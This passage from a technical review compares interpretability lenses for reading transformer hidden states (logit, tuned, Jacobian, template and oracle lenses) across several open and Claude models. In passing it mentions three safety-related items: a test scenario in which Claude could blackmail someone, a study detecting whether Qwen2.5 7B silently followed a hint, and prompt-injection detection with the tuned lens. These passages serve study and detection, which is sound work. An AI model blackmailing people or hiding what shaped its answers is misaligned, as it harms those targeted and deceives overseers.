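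*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports a handful of such coordinates in every transformer tested, with values 10 to 100 times the median. Their effect can be especially strong at the first token of the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, Timkey and van Schijndel found that the hidden states of pairs of first tokens had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere.

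*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the extreme values in Qwen3-4B arise in one layer and consistently affect the first token. The normalisation before that layer's feed-forward block amplifies a few coordinates, and the block then amplifies them much further. A jump in the readings at the first token may therefore reflect a change of scale, so it is safer to leave that position out of averages.

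### GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

The plain lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2, but in 2021 nostalgebraist found that it failed on GPT-Neo, an open replication of GPT-3. His workaround was to pass the hidden state through the model's last layer before applying the normalisation and W_U:

W_U norm(h_l + F_(L−1)(h_l))

The extended version helped only partly. Belrose and colleagues tried it on GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, with a passage from the abstract of the 2017 paper that introduced transformers. They found no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

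The lens fails quite differently on BLOOM and OPT-125M, where the input token often remains the top prediction for more than half of the layers. In the smallest BLOOM model, the lens gives that token a very high probability at many layers and positions. Both models tie their embeddings, so a hidden state that still resembles the input embedding will score high for the input token. Tying can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 also ties its embeddings and doesn't behave this way.

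Petrowitsch and colleagues overstate slightly when they write that the lens fails entirely on BLOOM and OPT. An echo of the input may fairly describe what the hidden state most resembles, but someone who assumes that every reading is a prediction of the next token will misunderstand it.

### Bias, and why the layers are not a belief being updated

Belrose and colleagues call a lens biased if it gives some tokens more probability on average than the model's output does. To measure this, they average the lens's distributions over all positions in a large sample of text, do the same for the model's final distributions, and compute the KL divergence of the model's average from the lens's average.

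An unbiased lens can still be useless. If the answer is "Berlin" for half of the texts and "Paris" for the other half, a lens that always gives each answer a probability of 50 percent has no bias, while one that always gives "Paris" 90 percent and "Berlin" 10 percent has a bias of 0.74 bits.

In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers, even with the last layer included. In the example with two cities, a bias of 4 bits would mean giving "Paris" a probability of 99.9 percent for every text. For comparison, the average output of Pythia 160M has a bias of only 0.0068 bits relative to that of Pythia 12B, a model 75 times its size.

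Bias also limits how accurate the lens can be at individual positions. The divergence between two average distributions is never larger than the average of the divergences at each position, so a lens with a bias of 4 bits must be off by at least 4 bits per position on average.

Belrose and colleagues object to reading the layers from bottom to top as a belief that the model revises as it finds more evidence. A rational belief can't change in a predictable direction, because if I know that I will be more confident of something tomorrow, I should already be more confident today. But the predictions of a biased lens do change predictably. Suppose the lens always gives "Berlin" 10 percent, and the answer turns out to be "Berlin" half of the time. Someone betting against the lens could buy a ticket for 10 cents that pays one dollar for "Berlin", and would get back 50 cents on average.

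So when "Berlin" climbs from 10 percent in a middle layer to 69 percent in the last layer, part of the rise may be the bias disappearing. One way to check is to measure how much "Berlin" rises between the same two layers on unrelated texts.

Evidence that doesn't depend on the lens supports the broader idea that layers gradually refine a prediction. In Pythia 6.9B, every layer's update pointed towards a lower prediction error at least 95 percent of the time. But the cosine similarity between the update and the direction of steepest improvement never exceeded 0.05. Most of each update therefore doesn't directly improve the current guess, and a list of next tokens may show little of it.

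### Where a model normalises

The formula behind the lens assumes that a model normalises the input to each block and leaves the running sum alone. Models differ in this respect. If B is one attention or feed-forward block, the main variants are:

| Placement | New hidden state | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Before the block (pre-norm) | h + B(norm(h)) | GPT-2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 |
| Before and after the block (peri-norm) | h + norm(B(norm(h))) | Gemma 2, GLM-4 |
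| After the block only | h + norm(B(h)) | OLMo 2 |
| After the addition (post-norm) | norm(h + B(h)) | The original transformer |

Papers use different terms for OLMo 2's normalisation. *Peri-LN* (2025) groups OLMo 2 with Gemma 2, while *LayerRoPE* (2026) calls OLMo 2 post-norm but notes that it normalises the block's output before adding it to the running sum. The lens depends on that sum staying intact, which it does in the first three rows.

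In the last row, each layer rescales the whole sum, so the final hidden state is no longer an earlier one plus a series of updates. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adapts the lens to such a model, a version of the chess program Leela. The adapted lens sets the later updates to zero but still applies all the later normalisations, without their learned offsets.

Gemma 2 and GLM-4 keep the sum intact but may have another disadvantage. *LayerRoPE* reports that the gains on the outputs of their feed-forward blocks grow almost steadily with depth. These gains determine the length of the vector each block adds, so a lens that skips the last layers may miss some of the largest updates. Nobody seems to have tested how much this affects the readings.

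### Tied embeddings and the first layers

Tying the input and output embeddings mostly affects readings near the input. In a tied model, the lens can recover a token from its own embedding. The same reading should give arbitrary tokens in an untied model, because its input and output vectors can be practically unrelated.

But sharing the matrix doesn't make early layers easier to read. The gap that Lopardo and colleagues measured between the tied and untied OLMo models at the input layer persisted through the early layers and narrowed gradually. They also found that early layers diverged more from the final output in GPT-Neo, which is tied, than in Pythia, which isn't, and more in a smaller, tied Qwen3 model than in a larger, untied one.

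Their explanation is that the output side dominates early training. In the first 1,000 steps of a tied OLMo run, about 70 percent of the training signal to the shared matrix came from its role in the output. Multiplying the signal from the input side by five reduced the matrix's similarity to an untied output matrix from 0.384 to 0.369. This supports the explanation, but the effect is small. Each comparison also uses only one pair of training runs, and the two Qwen3 models differ in size as well as in whether their input and output matrices are tied.

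### Rare tokens in early layers

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) sorted the vocabularies of GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B by how often each token occurs in English Wikipedia. They then recorded the top token at every layer while the models continued Wikipedia passages.

The logit lens and the tuned lens give different results for the early layers. With the logit lens, most top tokens in these layers were outside the 1,000 most frequent. With the tuned lens, the ten most frequent tokens, which are words like "the", made up more than 75 percent of the top tokens at the first layer of Pythia 6.9B.

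Gupta and colleagues distrust the logit lens here because a list of tokens unrelated to the text would nearly always begin with a rare one. In a vocabulary of 50,000, 98 percent of tokens are outside the 1,000 most frequent. They also found that in the early layers of Pythia 6.9B, the logit lens gave frequent tokens a much lower average probability than the model's output did, and that this gap narrowed in later layers. If later layers routinely add a constant that favours common words, its absence from earlier layers might explain part of the gap.

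### How the plain lens does on newer models

Much of the recent evidence comes from researchers who used the lens for another purpose and checked whether it was good enough. They found it anywhere from nearly perfect to useless, depending on the model, the layer and the question.

The logit lens's best result is for DeepSeek-V3. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), the model had to recall two numbers and add them, with ten meaningless dots before the answer. The logit lens recovered both numbers and their sum from the hidden states at the dots, in layers 30 to 60. A Jacobian lens found them no earlier and no more reliably, and the two lenses' accuracies were within two percentage points of each other. However, the paper compared only number tokens, which removes most of the competition from irrelevant words, and tested only the 244 problems the model had solved.

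The logit lens did somewhat worse than the tuned lens on Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) looked for correct answers in the hidden states of models that had answered wrongly, and found them in 27 to 33 percent of these failures with the logit lens and 34 to 41 percent with the tuned lens. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found no significant difference when switching to a tuned lens, but it describes that check as exploratory and used only one random seed.

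A coding mistake can also easily look like a failure of the lens. An earlier version of the Qwen3 study applied the final normalisation twice. Without gains, the second normalisation would be harmless because the first already brings the vector to its standard length, but with gains, each coordinate is multiplied by its gain twice. The top token then matched the model's real output in at most 34 percent of cases, compared with 98 to 100 percent after the correction. Checking that the lens reproduces the model's output at the last layer helps rule out such mistakes before attributing poor readings to the lens.

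How well the lens matches the final output can also differ greatly between similar models. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) measures how often the model's final top token is among the lens's top three. For Qwen2.5-Omni, this reached 40 percent in the middle layers. For Kimi-Audio, it was zero before layer 19, then rose sharply at layer 21 and quickly approached 100 percent.

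*J-Space* (2026) gives a single example from Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The text was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", and the results are shown from layer 15 onward. The logit lens gave "been", "not" and "a" in the lower layers shown, "spider" and "legs" after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The early words are reasonable continuations of "has", so the lens may well have been reading a shallow guess correctly. But the Jacobian lens already ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, so anyone using only the logit lens would have concluded that the idea appeared in a later layer than it did.

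### Misleading words and noise

A bad reading can be empty, with words unrelated to the text, or wrong, with words that suggest something false. The state (3, 1, 30) gives a nearly empty reading because the three tokens get almost equal probabilities. The state (3, 5, 0) gives a wrong reading because "Paris" is a sensible answer to a question about capitals.

Empty readings are usually easy to recognise because their top tokens tend to be rare fragments unrelated to one another or to the text. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes these readings as gibberish or as distributions spread over many tokens, and describes the lens as most informative in the last third of a network. A high probability doesn't rule out noise, though, because the normalisation can amplify a small, meaningless vector as much as any other.

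Wrong readings are more dangerous because they can be mistaken for results. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) used lenses to test whether a language model distinguished dogs from cats in images passed through a vision adapter, which turns parts of an image into vectors the model can process. When a picture contained a cat and no dog, the logit lens still ranked "dog" above "cat" in the parts of the image showing the cat until about layer 45. Someone who had tested only pictures of dogs would have concluded that the lens recognised dogs.

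To correct for this, the researchers subtracted how often "dog" won on cat pictures from how often it won on dog pictures. By this measure, the logit lens was weak and unstable before about layer 50, while the Jacobian lens distinguished dogs and cats from the first layer onward. The test used only six pictures of each animal. In three smaller Qwen models, the logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens in the late layers.

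Comparing only a few candidate words can make a layer appear to favor one of them when it ranks none of them highly. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) covers models that judge whether news is fake by answering A or B. In the middle layers, the top token was often an ordinary word, and the answer letters weren't yet near the top. Rescaling only the probabilities of A and B to add up to 1 hides this and suggests an answer that the full ranking doesn't support. The researchers therefore rely on the upper layers.

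Both kinds of error are easier to catch with a second set of texts that should give a different reading. An empty reading will change in ways unrelated to the change in the texts, while a reading that comes from bias will hardly change, as when the lens returned "dog" for texts about cats.

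## How the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens correct the reading

The logit lens goes wrong mainly because it applies W_U to hidden states that the remaining layers haven't finished changing. The later tuned lens and Jacobian lens keep its final steps but first multiply the hidden state by a matrix that differs for each layer. The tuned lens learns this matrix by training to match the model's output. The Jacobian lens calculates it from how small changes in a hidden state affect later layers. The two can give very different readings of the same hidden state, and researchers disagree about how useful the tuned lens is for finding a model's intermediate steps.

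### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens in two steps. The logit lens replaces the sum of all later updates with zero. They first replaced that zero with a constant vector b_l, learned separately for each layer. In the toy example where later layers add (0, −4, 0) to every text, b_l would be that vector. Adding it turns the state (3, 5, 0) into (3, 1, 0), and the probability of "Berlin" returns to 69 percent.

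A constant can't correct for directions that change with depth, so the second step adds a matrix A_l:

TunedLens(h_l) = W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l)

If the remaining layers rotate the hidden state by 27 degrees in total, A_l can learn to apply the whole rotation at once.

Training starts from the logit lens, with b_l set to zero and A_l set to the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged. It then adjusts A_l and b_l, but not the model, to minimise the average KL divergence of the model's final output from the lens's prediction. The lens is trained to match the model's output rather than the correct next word, so training doesn't push it to learn more than the model has learned.

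Belrose and colleagues trained their lenses for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens in total. Training lenses for all layers of a model took less than an hour on a server with eight A40 GPUs. They also tried learning a new W_U for each layer, but this needed considerably more training and often gave worse predictions.

The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. Perplexity measures how uncertain a set of predictions is about real text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The tuned lens also had much less bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B.

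The corrections transfer well between neighbouring layers, but not equally well in both directions. A correction trained on a layer with rogue dimensions and applied to a layer without them does worse than the reverse.

Lenses also transfer between related models. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and used it on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On ordinary text, its divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna itself, and on a set of conversations the two lenses did not differ significantly.

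A lens can make better predictions and still rely on different information from the model. To check for this, the team developed causal basis extraction, which resembles PCA but ranks directions by influence instead of variance. It searches for the direction whose removal changes the lens's output most, then for the most influential direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. Removing a direction means replacing each hidden state's projection onto it with the average projection.

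The researchers then removed the same directions while the model ran. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. They found no direction that strongly influenced the lens but had little influence on the model. In a second test, on Pythia 160M, they replaced the values along the ten most influential directions with values from another text. The resulting changes in the tuned lens's predictions matched the changes in the model's output somewhat better than the changes in the logit lens's predictions did.

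These tests compare effects on the final prediction, so they can't show whether the lens reveals the steps that lead to it. Suppose a hidden state contains "France" and later layers use it to produce "Paris". A lens that decodes this hidden state as "Paris" would pass the tests, because removing "France" would change both the lens's prediction and the model's.

### The Jacobian lens

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. If we change one coordinate of the hidden state at position t very slightly and run the rest of the model, the final hidden states change at position t and at every later position, because attention carries information forward. A Jacobian is a table of these changes per unit of the original change, with one column for each coordinate we could have changed.

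The lens uses an average of many such tables:

J_l = average of ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(l,t)

The average covers all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. This gives one square matrix per layer, and the reading is

JLens(h_l) = W_U norm(J_l h_l)

Setting J_l to the identity matrix turns the Jacobian lens into the logit lens. The two lenses should agree at the last layer, where a position's hidden state is already the final one.

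Computing J_l takes one backward pass (the procedure that computes derivatives during training) for each coordinate of the hidden state, and each pass covers all layers. This computation uses about 500 times less text than training a tuned lens did. The download page *Jacobian Lens* has precomputed matrices for several open models.

Each row of W_U J_l is a direction for one token at layer l. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) first multiplies the gains of the final normalisation into W_U, then shows that each averaged row still points in the direction that increases its token's score fastest, on average over contexts. Researchers can therefore add a row to a hidden state to promote a word, or subtract it to suppress the word.

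The size of J_l means nothing by itself. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) points out that for any positive number a_l, there is a network that computes the same function but has a_l h_l as its hidden state at layer l. If the final hidden state keeps its scale, J_l shrinks by the same factor:

(J_l / a_l)(a_l h_l) = J_l h_l

The entries of J_l change without changing the reading. Token ranks can therefore be compared across layers, but a larger Jacobian at one layer isn't evidence that that layer matters more.

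### Why the average matters and what it loses

The Jacobian for a single prompt combines a direction's general effect on the model's output with effects specific to that prompt. Suppose that slightly strengthening the "France" direction always raises the score of "France" by 1. In the one prompt out of 100 whose answer is a capital, it also raises "Paris" by 3, and in another whose answer is a language, it raises "French" by 3. In the capital prompt, the largest effect is on "Paris". Averaged over all 100 prompts, the effect on "France" is still 1, while the effects on "Paris" and "French" are only 0.03 each.

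Including later positions also matters. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at Anthropic's invitation, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", although "basketball" is unlikely to come next. The word may well come later, so the Jacobian lens can pick it up at "Jordan", while a lens for the next token is less likely to.

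Nanda adds that in Gurnee and colleagues' tests, versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens. So most of the measured gain seems to come from including later tokens, although the lens's inventors emphasise correcting for drift. They do report that the restricted version reads better than the logit lens in earlier layers, but this is an impression from examples.

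Averaging also hides some effects. If strengthening a direction raises the score for "Paris" in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, the two effects cancel in J_l. A linear map also can't represent a threshold. If later layers respond only to whether a coordinate exceeds 1, small changes that don't cross 1 have no effect, and the lens may miss information that the model uses.

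### Why a tuned lens can skip ahead

Gurnee and colleagues consider the tuned lens less useful than the plain logit lens for finding intermediate steps. They report that it tends to show the model's eventual answer in layers that still contain an earlier step.

In a small example, hidden states have two coordinates, and the vectors in W_U are (2, 0) for "France" and (0, 2) for "Paris". In prompts that ask for a capital, later layers add 6 to the second coordinate if the first is above 1. In the training texts, the first coordinate is always 0 or 2.

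The state (2, 0) contains only "France", and the model turns it into (2, 6). A tuned lens can reproduce this exactly by adding three times the first coordinate to the second, so it gives "Paris" a probability of 86 percent. The Jacobian lens measures the effects of small changes. Moving the first coordinate from 2 to 2.01 doesn't cross the threshold, so it doesn't affect the second coordinate. J_l is therefore the identity matrix, and the lens gives "France" a probability of 94 percent.

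Nanda explains the difference in the same way. Regression estimates the model's likely final representation from its current one, so it includes what later layers tend to compute. The Jacobian measures the effect of a tiny change, which isn't enough to trigger that further computation.

This advantage isn't guaranteed. Stein's lemma implies that if x follows a normal distribution, the average derivative of a function of x equals the slope that linear regression would find. If the first coordinate in the example followed a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, both methods would find a slope of about 2.4 (treating the jump at the threshold as a very steep slope). The Jacobian lens would then read (2, 0) as "Paris" too.

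*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes that real hidden states are far from normally distributed, partly because of their rogue dimensions. How much the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens differ depends partly on how a model's hidden states are distributed, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

Gurnee and colleagues propose the template lens for words made of several tokens. For each of about 12,700 words, Claude writes passages that end just before the word would appear. The researchers average the model's last hidden states over these passages, subtract the average for all other words, and correct for the covariance. They justify this with Stein's lemma, though they acknowledge that its assumptions don't hold exactly. The template lens can find "photosynthesis" where the Jacobian lens finds only "phot". But like the tuned lens, it also learns from correlations,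 so it sometimes skips ahead in early layers.

### Comparisons on Claude

The appendices of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compare the three main lenses on Claude models. One prompt has the answer "red" and the unspoken intermediate step "Mars". The Jacobian lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gives "Mars" and "red", but below 58 percent of the model's depth it gives only fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gives "red" from 38 percent onwards. In some layers "Mars" appears further down its lists, behind predictions of the output.

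For a larger comparison, the researchers assembled six sets of prompts, each prompt with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the input nor the predicted output. They checked how high each lens ranked this concept at its best layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and word associations, but substantial for translation, order of operations, rhyme and misspelled words.

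The tuned lens ranked last, and it revealed almost none of the concepts in the association and poetry sets. The next token in those sets was a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token was unlikely to reveal the concept.

These prompts suit the Jacobian lens, since every target is an unstated single-token word. But the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token at every depth, as its training would suggest, and the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens through most of the network. Which lens is best therefore depends on whether we want to predict the model's next token or find out what it is currently working with.

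Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the lenses' directions affect the computation. On the two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other lenses. Swapping one concept for another also changed the answer more often with the Jacobian lens's directions, in models of three sizes. Barez and colleagues write that the logit and tuned lenses are largely useless for interventions, which seems too strong if their directions have about half the effect of the Jacobian lens's.

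In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix A_l was practically the identity, and nearly all of the difference from the logit lens came from the constant b_l. The tuned lens's better predictions in those layers therefore came from a term that doesn't depend on the text. This may be why Gupta and colleagues saw so many words like "the" when they used a tuned lens on the first layer of Pythia, since a constant that improves predictions will favour common words.

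The details of the Jacobian lens made less difference. The researchers tried medians instead of means and held attention patterns fixed, and got fairly similar results. Their standard version for Claude Sonnet 4.5 stops the derivative just before the last layer, because including that layer sometimes added noise. With as few as 10 prompts, the lens beat the other two lenses at finding intermediate concepts, and more prompts improved it modestly.

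### An example in favour of the tuned lens

Oskin used the tuned lens on one of the legible transformers described earlier and found signs of intermediate steps. The prompt was "It was the best of times, it was the", which the model completed with "worst". Words related to this answer appeared from layer 3 with the tuned lens, but only in layers 9 to 11 of 12 with the logit lens.

At layer 3, "worst" was among the top five tokens for the feed-forward block's output. At layer 5, the top token for the feed-forward block was "opposite", and the attention block's tokens included "ever", "imaginable" and "possible". Oskin interprets these tokens as the model first computing that the word should be the opposite of a superlative and then selecting the word.

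"Worst" at layer 3 could equally be an example of skipping ahead, because it is the answer. "Opposite" is better evidence because it appears in neither the prompt nor the output and names a sensible intermediate step. But it is still one word in one example, from a single training run of a specially designed model with 125 million parameters.

The comparison also slightly favours the tuned lens, because Oskin applied the logit lens only at the last position but, with the tuned lens, chose the position that gave the most relevant words for each block. This choice affects the attention block's superlatives, which were read at the word "of", but apparently not "worst" or "opposite".

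The two findings may be compatible. Oskin read the outputs of single blocks, while Gurnee and colleagues read whole hidden states, in which the expected answer can rank above intermediate concepts. Researchers could test this by applying all three lenses to both kinds of vector in the same model. Until someone does, the evidence from six sets of prompts outweighs a single example, but it doesn't rule out that a tuned lens can show intermediate steps.

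The tuned lens works well for following a prediction as it develops. Belrose and colleagues used it on Pythia 12B to detect prompt injections, texts that try to override a model's instructions. By tracking how the answer probabilities changed across layers, they could distinguish manipulated from normal prompts almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. However, a simpler method based on the hidden states of one middle layer did as well or better on most tasks.

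### Replications on open models

An independent software project, *JLence*, reimplemented the Jacobian lens for two Qwen2.5 and two Gemma 2 models with up to 9 billion parameters. Its main prompt asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. "Paris" entered the top 100 tokens 12 to 26 layers earlier with the Jacobian lens than with the logit lens. In Gemma 2 9B, it ranked first at layer 25 with the Jacobian lens and at layer 31 with the logit lens.

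The readings of "France" are more informative than the early readings of "Paris", because "France" is an intermediate step and "Paris" is the final answer. In the smallest Qwen model, "France" was the top token at layer 6, just before "Paris" rose to the top five, which is the expected order. In Gemma 2 9B, "France" ranked just below "Paris" from layer 25 to layer 40.

*JLence* also compared how often each lens's top token matched the model's. In the middle layers of the smallest model, the logit lens matched at least as often as the Jacobian lens. At layer 19 of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the Jacobian lens matched 11 percent of the time and the logit lens 3 percent. On Claude, by contrast, the Jacobian lens was the worst predictor through most of the network, although the main measure there was KL divergence.

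The directions were not always specific to one country. Exchanging the "France" direction for the "China" direction in Gemma 2 9B changed the model's answer for the capital of France to Beijing, but it also changed the answer for the capital of Germany to Beijing. In Qwen2.5 7B, the answer for Germany did not change.

The benefit of the correction varies a lot between models and tasks. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested models that run some of their layers repeatedly. When one of these models was asked to think of a sport without naming it, the Jacobian lens gave the sport a probability of 54 percent at a middle layer, while the logit lens gave only punctuation, with probabilities around 0.1 percent. In another model, Huginn-0125, the logit lens already found the right word throughout, and the Jacobian lens mainly increased its probability. The logit lens did about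 as well as the Jacobian lens on the addition problems in DeepSeek-V3.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, reports the least favourable result for the Jacobian lens. On 60 prompts, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This doesn't contradict the results on Claude, where the Jacobian lens was also weak at predicting the next token, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

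The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the next five tokens, which is more surprising because it is supposed to capture what the model may say later. But this doesn't directly test whether the lens finds unspoken steps, since a concept can be available to a model without appearing in the next few words. The matrices came from 30 sequences at first and later from 150. Excluding the first 16 or 32 positions of each sequence improved the lens's typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, still far behind the logit lens. On Claude, excluding the first few positions had made no meaningful difference.

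In the same post, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers after the author set all but the largest 1 percent of entries in J_l to zero. However, its top token across the 60 prompts was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas. Common tokens are often correct, so a lens that always lists them can get good ranks without reading anything from the layer.

Nanda, whose team reproduced some of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, regards the Jacobian lens as a straightforward upgrade to the logit lens, but expects it to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. A reader commenting on his review reports using a precomputed lens to detect whether Qwen2.5 7B had followed a hint without saying so. The lens scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a method that only counts words in the text, a smaller difference than the margin the reader had set in advance. The lens readings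 could still be correct, but they may add little when the transcript already contains most of the evidence.

### Having the model describe a vector

Patchscopes, which Minder and colleagues used alongside the logit lens, inserts the vector into a second prompt and lets the model continue, instead of applying W_U to the vector directly. If the second prompt repeats words, as in "cat → cat, blue → blue, x →", and the vector is inserted at "x", the model should output the word the vector represents. A prompt with a few names and short descriptions can produce a phrase instead of a single word.

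The remaining layers translate the vector, partly through nonlinear steps that a matrix can't reproduce. But they can also add information. A model asked to describe a vector for "Eiffel Tower" may mention Paris even if the vector didn't contain it.

The layer where the vector is inserted also matters. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) uses a related method, the V-Lens, on models that produce images as well as text. The V-Lens centres and rescales a hidden state and inserts it into a request for a drawing. The researchers chose the latest layer at which the model could still draw recognisable objects from known words. This was layer 8 of 28 in the model BAGEL and layer 27 of 28 in Show-o2.

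Gurnee and colleagues' oracle lens limits what the describing model can make up. They train a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 to suggest short phrases for a hidden state. A second model, which stays fixed, converts each phrase into a vector, and they reward the first model if a weighted sum of these vectors comes close to the hidden state. In a test where Claude could blackmail someone, the Jacobian lens gave only "black", while the oracle lens gave "blackmail him by revealing". On average, the phrases explained 31 percent of the variance, after rescaling to even out the directions. The method requires training two extra models.

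### A token table for each layer

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, objects to trained lenses in general because one then has to understand the lens as well as the model. His alternative is the layer-native token table. He picks one position in a set of texts, puts the same token t there in every text, and records the vector that enters the feed-forward block of layer l. The table's entry is the average over the texts c in the set C:

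E(l, t) = (1 / |C|) Σ_c z_l(c, t)

Here z_l(c, t) is the recorded vector and |C| is the number of texts. Repeating this for every token gives each layer its own vocabulary of vectors, without training. To interpret a vector from layer l, one compares it with that layer's entries instead of with W_U.

Oskin used the table to study how components in a small GPT-2-style model pass information to one another. When he read the sending component through W_U and the receiving one through its own layer's table, the two sides were practically uncorrelated (−0.02). When he used the receiving layer's table for both, the correlation was 0.28, and the real connections beat random ones in 76 percent of cases. That correlation is modest, but using W_U alone would have suggested that there was no connection.

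The table also helped predict which tokens activate a feed-forward unit. It recovered about 59 percent of the eight tokens that activate a unit most strongly, 37 times as many as chance, but it did worse than chance further down the list. About three quarters of what activates a unit did not match any single token in the vocabulary, which limits any method that relies on single tokens.

An entry in this table describes the state that a token produces as input, while a Jacobian lens vector describes the output that a state leads to. The entry for "France" may therefore differ from the direction that leads to the output "France". The table is more useful for finding what a component responds to than for reading the answer the model is about to give.

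| Method | What it needs | Fitted to | Where it helps | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The model alone | Nothing | Late layers and quick checks | Gives unrelated or wrong words when earlier layers use different directions |
| Tuned lens | Tens of millions of tokens and a short training run | The model's final output | Following the next-token prediction through the layers | Can show the answer in place of an intermediate step, or ignore the text in early layers |
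| Jacobian lens | Derivatives from 10 to 1,000 prompts, or a precomputed matrix | Nothing, but averages effects on current and later outputs | Unspoken steps in middle layers | Misses effects that cancel or depend on thresholds, and predicts the next token poorly |
| Template lens | A word list and a few hundred passages per word | Hidden states just before each word | Words made of several tokens | Can skip ahead, and shows a few words almost everywhere |
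| Patchscopes | A second prompt and a suitable layer for the vector | Nothing | Descriptions longer than one token | Can add the model's own associations |
| Layer-native token table | Runs with every token in many texts | Nothing, but averages hidden states | What a component responds to | Describes input tokens, and has no entry for concepts without a token |

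## What a list of words leaves out

Even a lens with the right coordinates for every layer would return only a ranked list of tokens. Part of a hidden state hardly affects any token's score. Other parts carry information that can't be expressed by a single token, or that is lost when we keep only the top of the list.

### Directions that the unembedding matrix barely reads

The singular value decomposition of W_U, used earlier as a dictionary of directions and tokens, also shows which directions are weakly read, meaning that even a long step along them changes the logits very little. These are the directions with small singular values. The format direction in the toy vocabulary is an extreme case, with a singular value of 0.

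Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, studied the 5 percent of directions with the smallest singular values in three Llama 2 models. Cancedda called these directions dark, by analogy with dark matter, and found that they serve mainly as attention sinks. An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention over the tokens so far, even when there is no useful information to retrieve. Models learn to put the surplus on the first token, whose content should then disturb the prediction as little as possible. Cancedda had expected the dark directions to hold long-range information about the text without interfering with next-token prediction.

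In the 13-billion-parameter model, the feed-forward block in layer 3 adds a very long vector to the first token's hidden state, almost all of it in weakly read directions. The vector stays there until the last few layers erase it. Deleting the weakly read part of the hidden states raised the prediction error sharply, and so did deleting it at the first token alone. Swapping that part between texts had no such effect. Every text starts with the same token, so the swap leaves the first token's hidden state unchanged, and Cancedda concluded that the first token was what mattered.

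Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that a few neurons in the last feed-forward block of GPT-2 small write long vectors almost entirely into directions that the unembedding matrix maps close to 0. The matrix has 768 singular values, which drop almost to 0 at around the 755th. Katz and Belinkov had suggested that such neurons supply a fixed bias, but Stolfo and colleagues found that they regulate the model's confidence through the final normalisation.

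The neurons work like the rogue dimension in the earlier toy example. They lengthen the hidden state, so the normalisation shrinks all logits by the same factor and the model becomes less confident. The order of the tokens stays the same, so a list without probabilities would not show the change.

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average value and measured how much the prediction error changed. They did this with the normalisation's divisor free to change, and again with it held constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six of these confidence-regulating neurons, holding the divisor constant removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. Direct logit attribution also holds the divisor constant, so it can easily overlook these neurons. The researchers found similar neurons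 in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) states the general limit as a proposition. A change δ in the hidden state changes the logits by exactly W_U δ, so even a large change barely affects the output if it lies in directions that W_U reads weakly. The proposition leaves out the final normalisation, so Stolfo's neurons are an exception. It still explains why benchmarks and other output-based measures can miss computation that a model does in weakly read directions.

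### Copying from the text

Later work suggests that weakly read directions do more than Cancedda found. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) changed the weakly read part of the hidden states at every token except the first. They gave models a sequence of 64 random tokens and then repeated it, a pattern that models normally copy almost perfectly. When they swapped the weakly read parts between sequences, four consecutive layers at a time, Qwen3-8B's copying accuracy fell almost to zero across a wide range of early and middle layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell much less.

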